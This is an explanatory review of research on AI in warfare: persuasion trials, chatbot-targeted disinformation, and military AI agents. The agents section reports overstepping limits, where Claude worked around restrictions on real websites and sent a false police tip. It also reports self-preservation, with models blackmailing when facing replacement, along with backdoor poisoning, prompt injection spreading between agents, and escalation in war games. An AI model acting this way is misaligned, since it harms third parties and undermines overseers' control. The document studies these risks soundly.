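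The broader conclusion has held up better. Watling and Reynolds found that most small attack drones still missed, and that they worked best with artillery. Drones made movement near the front extremely dangerous for both armies but didn't let either break through, and Russia captured less than one per cent of Ukraine in 2025. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Ukraine and the New Way of War* summarises a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article in which Rebecca Lissner and John Kawika Warden also see a mixture of old and new and urge care in drawing lessons. Neither side in Ukraine controls the air, for example, so a war between countries with stronger air forces might look quite different. Rickli and Mantellassi acknowledge limits to what one unfinished war can show.

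### Cognitive warfare

The Ukraine study describes cyber operations as better suited to subversion than to destruction. Subversion means secretly turning a society's own institutions and habits against it. In *Peace of Mind*, Rickli, Mantellassi and Glasser (2023) had already argued that subversion would become much more effective. They define cognitive warfare as subversion that targets how people understand and make decisions. Unlike propaganda, which is used to control what people hear about an election, for instance, cognitive warfare is used to control how they respond to it.

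According to Rickli and colleagues, subversion used to produce disappointing results because it needed trained agents, extensive coordination, a large audience and detailed knowledge of individuals. AI could ease all four constraints, since software can write messages, run accounts and tailor the approach to each person. They also expect brain-reading devices to leave people more exposed, though this remains speculative. The laws of war offer little protection because they define an attack mainly by physical force and visible damage.

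They therefore propose "subversion control", a counterpart to arms control with red lines, bans and rules of behaviour. This would be difficult because a treaty needs some way to establish who broke it, and they say a cognitive attack is hard to detect and easy to deny. They also fear that states will be tempted to attack first. A nuclear first strike may destroy the other side's weapons, but a disinformation campaign doesn't disarm anyone, so the advantage of going first is much smaller.

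Their main example is Russia's campaign in the 2016 American election, whose fake accounts drew more than 263 million engagements on Facebook and Instagram, though an engagement may be a like from someone who already agreed. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Americans' exposure to the Russian accounts on Twitter and found no meaningful link to changes in attitudes or voting. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. The study covered only one platform, but it is better evidence than a count of engagements. Rickli and colleagues concede that effects are hard to quantify and that such tactics have a mixed record.

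Rickli's language became stronger after that. "Weapons of mass disinformation" appears in the title of a January 2025 article in the *Geneva Policy Outlook*. GCSP's *Enhancing Cognitive Security and Societal Resilience to Counter Cognitive Warfare* (2025), which Rickli wrote with Knappe, calls the misuse of information "a new kind of WMD". It opens with Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 after a little-known far-right candidate won the first round. Romanian intelligence described hostile activity that suggested Russian interference. But the news site Snoop later reported that a mainstream Romanian party had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping the candidate. Nobody has established how many votes any of this changed.

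Rickli and Knappe propose "cognitive security", which means making people harder to manipulate so that attackers have less reason to try. They point to Finland, which teaches children about disinformation from primary school, and to a Swedish government handbook on spotting it. The European Union's security research institute (EUISS, 2025) similarly recommends shifting from tracking hostile campaigns to reducing the weaknesses they exploit. These measures are cheap and would also be useful against ordinary fraud, so the case for them doesn't depend on the comparison with weapons of mass destruction.

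Military vocabulary also carries a risk. If governments describe opinion as a battlefield, they can more easily treat unwelcome opinions as enemy action. Pierrick Devidal, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that if militaries are going to treat brains as battlefields, the time to prevent humanitarian harm is now (Devidal, 2026).

### How persuasive is AI?

Experiments published in 2025 show that chatbots can change people's minds. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults and reported the results in *Science* that December. A model they had optimised for persuasion moved people who initially disagreed with it by about 26 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about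 four points towards her. This effect was much smaller, on a subject people care about more, but it was still several times the usual effect of a political advertisement.

These results support Rickli's concern but not all of his explanation. Hackenburg's team found that tailoring the argument to the individual added very little. The models persuaded mainly by producing a lot of factual claims, and the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Francesco Salvi and colleagues did find a benefit from tailoring. When GPT-4 was given a few personal details about its opponent in an online debate, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. There is strong evidence that AI argues well, but whether detailed personal knowledge is what makes it dangerous is still in dispute.

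These volunteers had all agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a foreign propagandist must first get people's attention and then compete with their friends, their party and everything else on their phones. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who think fears about AI and elections are exaggerated, stress this difficulty. False stories were already plentiful before generative AI and mostly reach people who are looking for them, so making more changes little. The 2024 elections fit this view. The Munich Security Conference found no sign that AI-generated content had significantly affected them, although it expected more persuasive tools in future. Access Now, a digital rights group, found that deepfakes had spread widely in India's election but had apparently changed few minds.

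On present evidence, the comparison between disinformation and weapons of mass destruction is much too strong. Disinformation only works if people believe it, and others can rebut it, while a nuclear weapon does immense and permanent damage whatever people believe. The persuasion trials do suggest a narrower danger. Whoever controls a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, so a company or government that quietly adjusted one could influence far more people than a network of fake accounts could.

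### Disinformation aimed at chatbots

Outsiders may be able to influence a chatbot without controlling it. In *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, Rickli and Knappe describe "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with false stories so that language models absorb them. They warn that AI agents could produce such material in bulk. They also cite a study by Anthropic and British partners in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden vulnerability in a model. The vulnerability made models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Changing what a model reports about a war is a different and probably harder task, because the model will also have been trained on many accurate accounts.

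The best-known figure on grooming comes from NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites. In March 2025 it tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the "Pravda network", a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, and found that they repeated the falsehoods 33 per cent of the time. Some of its questions were neutral, but others assumed the story was true or asked the chatbot to help spread it. The figure is the failure rate on a difficult test, though people often misread it as the share of all chatbot answers that contain Russian propaganda.

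Maxim Alyukov and colleagues independently checked the claim in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year and got a much lower figure, with only 5 per cent of the answers they collected repeating disinformation. Eight per cent referred to Pravda sites, and most of those included a warning that the source was disputed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research group, found in October 2025 that 18 per cent of answers to questions about the war cited sources linked to the Russian state, but citing a source does not necessarily mean endorsing it.

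Alyukov's team also proposed a different cause. They found that the Pravda sites came up mainly when a question was so obscure that few reliable sources had covered it, a gap researchers call a data void. Rickli and Knappe mention data voids too, as a weakness that can exist without deliberate manipulation. If data voids are the main problem, retraining models on "trusted" data would help less than having reliable reporters cover obscure stories first.

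## The 2026 study of AI agents in war

*The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) examines what AI agents could do in all areas of war, from planning and logistics to cyberattacks and drone swarms. Rickli and Knappe draw on other people's research and ran no experiments. Many of their 368 notes cite company blogs and business journalism, which is a weakness in a field where sellers exaggerate. They do warn about "agent washing", the practice of selling ordinary chatbots as agents, and cite a 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies advertising agents had a real one.

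It is hard to tell who has used the study since it came out in April. The arms control site nonproliferation.eu lists it among its reading on AI, so specialists can find it there, but the listing doesn't show whether any have used it.

### Autonomy and agency

Rickli and Knappe define autonomy as the power to act and decide independently, and agency as the degree to which a system can adapt to reach a goal in a complex environment with little supervision. Agency requires some autonomy, but a system can have plenty of autonomy and hardly any agency. A landmine, for example, explodes without human approval but can't adapt to its circumstances.

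A system has more agency if its environment or goal is more complex, if it does more without help, or if it adapts better to the unexpected. AlphaGo, the program that became famous in 2016 for playing the board game Go, chose its own moves but had one goal and a board with fixed rules. An agent that books a trip has to cope with changing prices, vague instructions and websites that fail. Agency is therefore a matter of degree, and no agreed threshold separates an agent from a clever assistant.

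People still set the broad goals. Rickli and Knappe compare an AI agent with an estate agent, who works for a client within limits the client sets. The comparison makes responsibility look simpler than it is. A client can sue an estate agent who exceeds those limits, but the blame for an AI agent's mistake could fall on its developer, its operator or the commander who relied on it.

### Three military roles

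Rickli and Knappe sort military uses by what they do for an armed force. An analytical enabler helps people understand a situation and plan. A force multiplier lets existing forces do more. A disruptor changes the rules of the contest. The study's main table combines these roles with a rough timetable:

| | Analytical enabler | Force multiplier | Disruptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated since 2024 | Some abilities in experiments | Partly autonomous cyberattacks | Malware that adapts slightly, as a proof of concept |
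| Plausible in one to three years | Better awareness, planning, war games and suggested courses of action | Writing military software; fully autonomous cyberattacks | Autonomous influence operations |
| More than three years away, or speculative | None listed | Autonomous weapons that run a whole operation; physical defence by agents; closer teamwork with soldiers in combat | Fully adaptive malware; decentralised swarms; biological risks |

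The study's most striking example is the use of AI for analysis in the 2026 war with Iran. The American military reportedly used Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that incorporates the language model Claude, to propose and rank hundreds of targets. The military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Human control takes a lot of work at this rate, but the rate alone doesn't prove that the checks were superficial, because many officers can check targets at the same time.

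The table nevertheless lists only abilities shown in experiments for analytical agents. Rickli and Knappe probably count Maven as AI that supports analysts, not as an agent. That is defensible, but the distinction is slight, and relying on it makes the military use of such systems look further off than it is.

Weapons themselves have changed less. Fewer than 1 per cent of Ukraine's drones had AI enhancements in 2024, although those drones were reportedly up to four times as effective as others. Ukrainian manufacturers are reportedly trying to add language models to navigation software, so that an operator could tell a drone to enter a building and the drone would work out how. Such an agent would be a more capable surrogate than the drones Krieg and Rickli described in 2019.

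Drone swarms are further away. Rickli and Knappe know of no documented attack in which drones divided the targets among themselves without central direction, although China's military confirmed in January 2026 that one operator had controlled more than 200 drones in a test. To coordinate without central direction, drones would have to communicate despite jamming, avoid hitting each other and carry enough computing power and energy to do both.

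Nearly everything in the table's middle row is software for planning, programming, hacking or persuasion. Weapons that could run a whole operation appear only in the last row. An agent that drafts a list of targets is not a weapon, even if it largely determines whom the weapons hit. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons could therefore succeed completely and still leave most of the nearer-term uses unregulated.

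### How capable are agents?

In April, Rickli and Knappe judged that agents were improving quickly but still had limited practical value. They cited a Carnegie Mellon University test, reported in June 2025, in which the best agents completed only 25 per cent of their tasks in a simulated company. They also cited METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do. METR found that the length of programming task an agent could complete, measured by how long a person would need, was doubling every seven months. At that rate, agents could handle tasks about 2.7 times as long as in June 2025 by the time the study appeared, and about six times as long by December 2026. The 25 per cent figure was already old when they cited it and is now no guide to what agents can do.

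They were also uncertain whether agents could drive real scientific progress. Agents now can, at least in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

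A proof is weaker evidence about war because a computer can check every line, so an AI system's mistakes along the way do no harm. Nobody can check the choice of a target that way, and a wrong choice may kill people. Rickli and Knappe made a stronger point when they separated ability from reliability, which a study they cite found had improved only modestly in two years. An army needs to know how often an agent fails as well as the hardest task it can do.

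### Old faults and new ones

Agents inherit the faults of their language models, which sometimes invent facts or repeat biases from their training data, and developers can't fully explain why. Rickli and Knappe argue that autonomy amplifies these faults, because an error can become an action or the starting point for another agent's work. If an agent gets each step of a 50-step task right 98 per cent of the time, and nothing catches its mistakes, it will complete the task without an error only about 36 per cent of the time. Agents can check each other's work, as the study points out, but this helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes.

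Some faults appear only when agents deal with the outside world or with each other. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them. It may then pass the instructions to other agents, which tend to trust it. In one experiment that Rickli and Knappe cite, every multi-agent system was vulnerable to an attack that exploited this trust. Agents can also do damage when each one works as intended. For example, trading programs that react to one another can amplify stock market falls like that of 6 May 2010, when about $1 trillion of value temporarily disappeared. A stock exchange can suspend trading, but rival armies have no outside authority that could stop their agents.

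The obvious remedies are to restrict what an agent can reach and to have somebody watch it. Both reduce the benefit of having an agent. One that can't read the open web is safe from traps there but also misses useful information. A planning agent that waits for approval at every step works no faster than the officer who approves it. Some limits take away very little of that benefit, however, such as blocking an agent that analyses satellite images from sending orders, which it has no need to do.

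Anthropic has since provided an example of both the danger and the trade-off. In October 2026 it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That makes the tests safer but less like the conditions in which customers use the model. *Fortune* (2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, covered a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

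In April, Rickli and Knappe had to rely mostly on experiments that put models under artificial pressure. In one experiment, models facing replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail. The cases Anthropic reported are stronger evidence because they affected real websites, although some occurred during tests.

### Speed and the cost of attack

Military decisions often take 24 to 72 hours. An army whose agents reduced this to minutes could act before a slower enemy responded, but both sides would then have less time to check whether an apparent attack was real. Rickli made this argument about nuclear weapons in 2019, and the new study extends it to ordinary military planning. Rickli and Knappe also think agents could favour attackers, because automated cyberattacks may outpace human defenders, though automated defences could restore the balance.

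The study's main physical example is Operation Spider Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025. It puts the damage at $7 billion and the ratio of cost to damage between 1:50,000 and 1:100,000. These figures imply a cost of $70,000 to $140,000. President Zelensky said Ukraine had used 117 drones, which would make them about $600 to $1,200 each, roughly the price of a small drone.

The calculation therefore seems to leave out almost everything except the drones. Ukraine also needed trucks, intelligence, people inside Russia and about a year and a half of preparation. If these brought the cost to $10 million, the ratio would be 1:700, which is still extremely good for the attacker. But a single success can't show that attacking is cheap in general, because the cost of failed operations has to be counted too. The damage is also hard to price, because the $7 billion is Ukraine's own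 estimate and Russia no longer builds some of the aircraft it lost.

Even if the ratio is correct, it shows very little about AI, because Rickli and Knappe report only an allegation that some of the drones could recognise weak spots on the aircraft. AI agents would shift the balance further only if they made such attacks easier to prepare or repeat.

A government that expects AI agents to benefit attackers will want to have them before its rivals do. Rickli and Knappe accept that the first military to use agents well could gain a large advantage, but they warn that moving first might also be a disadvantage. An army that rushes may deploy agents with security flaws, and an enemy who finds a flaw could feed the agents false information. A slower rival could watch the failures and copy what worked.

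This is a good argument for caution in peacetime, but it is weaker in a war, because armies learn by using a technology as well as by watching others. Ukraine could hardly have waited for another country to work out how to use small drones. The argument may not slow a race much either, since every government can persuade itself that its own agents are secure.

### Language models in simulated crises

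As evidence that agents might escalate a conflict, Rickli and Knappe cite war games in which language models act as national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. In each game, eight copies of one model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

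Rickli and Knappe also cite *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which ran a more elaborate game with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

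Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

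The set-up encouraged some of this. Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them inclined to take risks, and in at least one scenario a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Only models played, so the study offers no direct comparison with people playing the same game.

A larger test from August 2026 suggests that inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, posing each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time and to threaten their use between 8 and 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model. But a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and it switched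 between nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 24 per cent of them. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent).

GPT-5.2 took part in both tests, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap in results. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games with at least one nuclear strike, and an average game lasted about 16 turns. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in more than a quarter of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the format, since a model in a long contest has to respond to threats and may have evidence that it is losing.

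Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, has a Pentagon contract to supply planning agents. It therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, though these results are unlikely to help it sell them. Rickli and Knappe worry most about models with a built-in tendency to escalate. A commander who knew about such a tendency could allow for it, but would find it much harder to allow for a model that might recommend a nuclear threat or advise against one depending on when it was asked.

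### Proposals for control

Rickli and Knappe end with a long list of recommendations. They say governments should set conditions when they buy agents and decide what an agent may do without approval. Armed forces should test their own agents by attacking them before an enemy does, and policymakers should agree on definitions, standardise evaluations and keep track of incidents. Rickli and Knappe think states could consider banning agents from uses where the agents can't meet legal requirements, such as some autonomous weapons, but they don't expect this to happen. They don't rank the proposals or explain who would enforce them.

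Incident reporting looks like the most useful proposal, because it would take few resources and replace some of the guesswork about how agents fail. Anthropic's October report is an example of what it could provide. But an army would find it much harder than a company to publish embarrassing mistakes, since its report might show an enemy where to attack.

Legal review is harder for AI agents. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. A missile that passes will probably behave the same way next year, but an agent's behavior may change if it learns from experience or receives a new language model. States would then have to repeat the review, and Rickli and Knappe suggest that states may also need a way to interrupt an agent that is causing harm.

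The study mostly treats wider military use of agents as something to prepare for. It cites *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, which instead describes agentic warfare as a choice that law and policy can constrain and argues that designers should build systems around human oversight. At the UN's informal talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, Bode (2026), a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, described human agency as a neglected part of human control. This matters for agents because an officer can be formally in charge but lack the time or information to disagree with a machine.

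Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's article *The AI arms race has a new front*, China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details.

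Rickli and Knappe doubted that governments would agree on comprehensive rules quickly, and so far they have been right. A written version of the promise would be worth having, but it would need to define involvement, because an officer who approves a target after a few seconds' thought is also involved in the decision.
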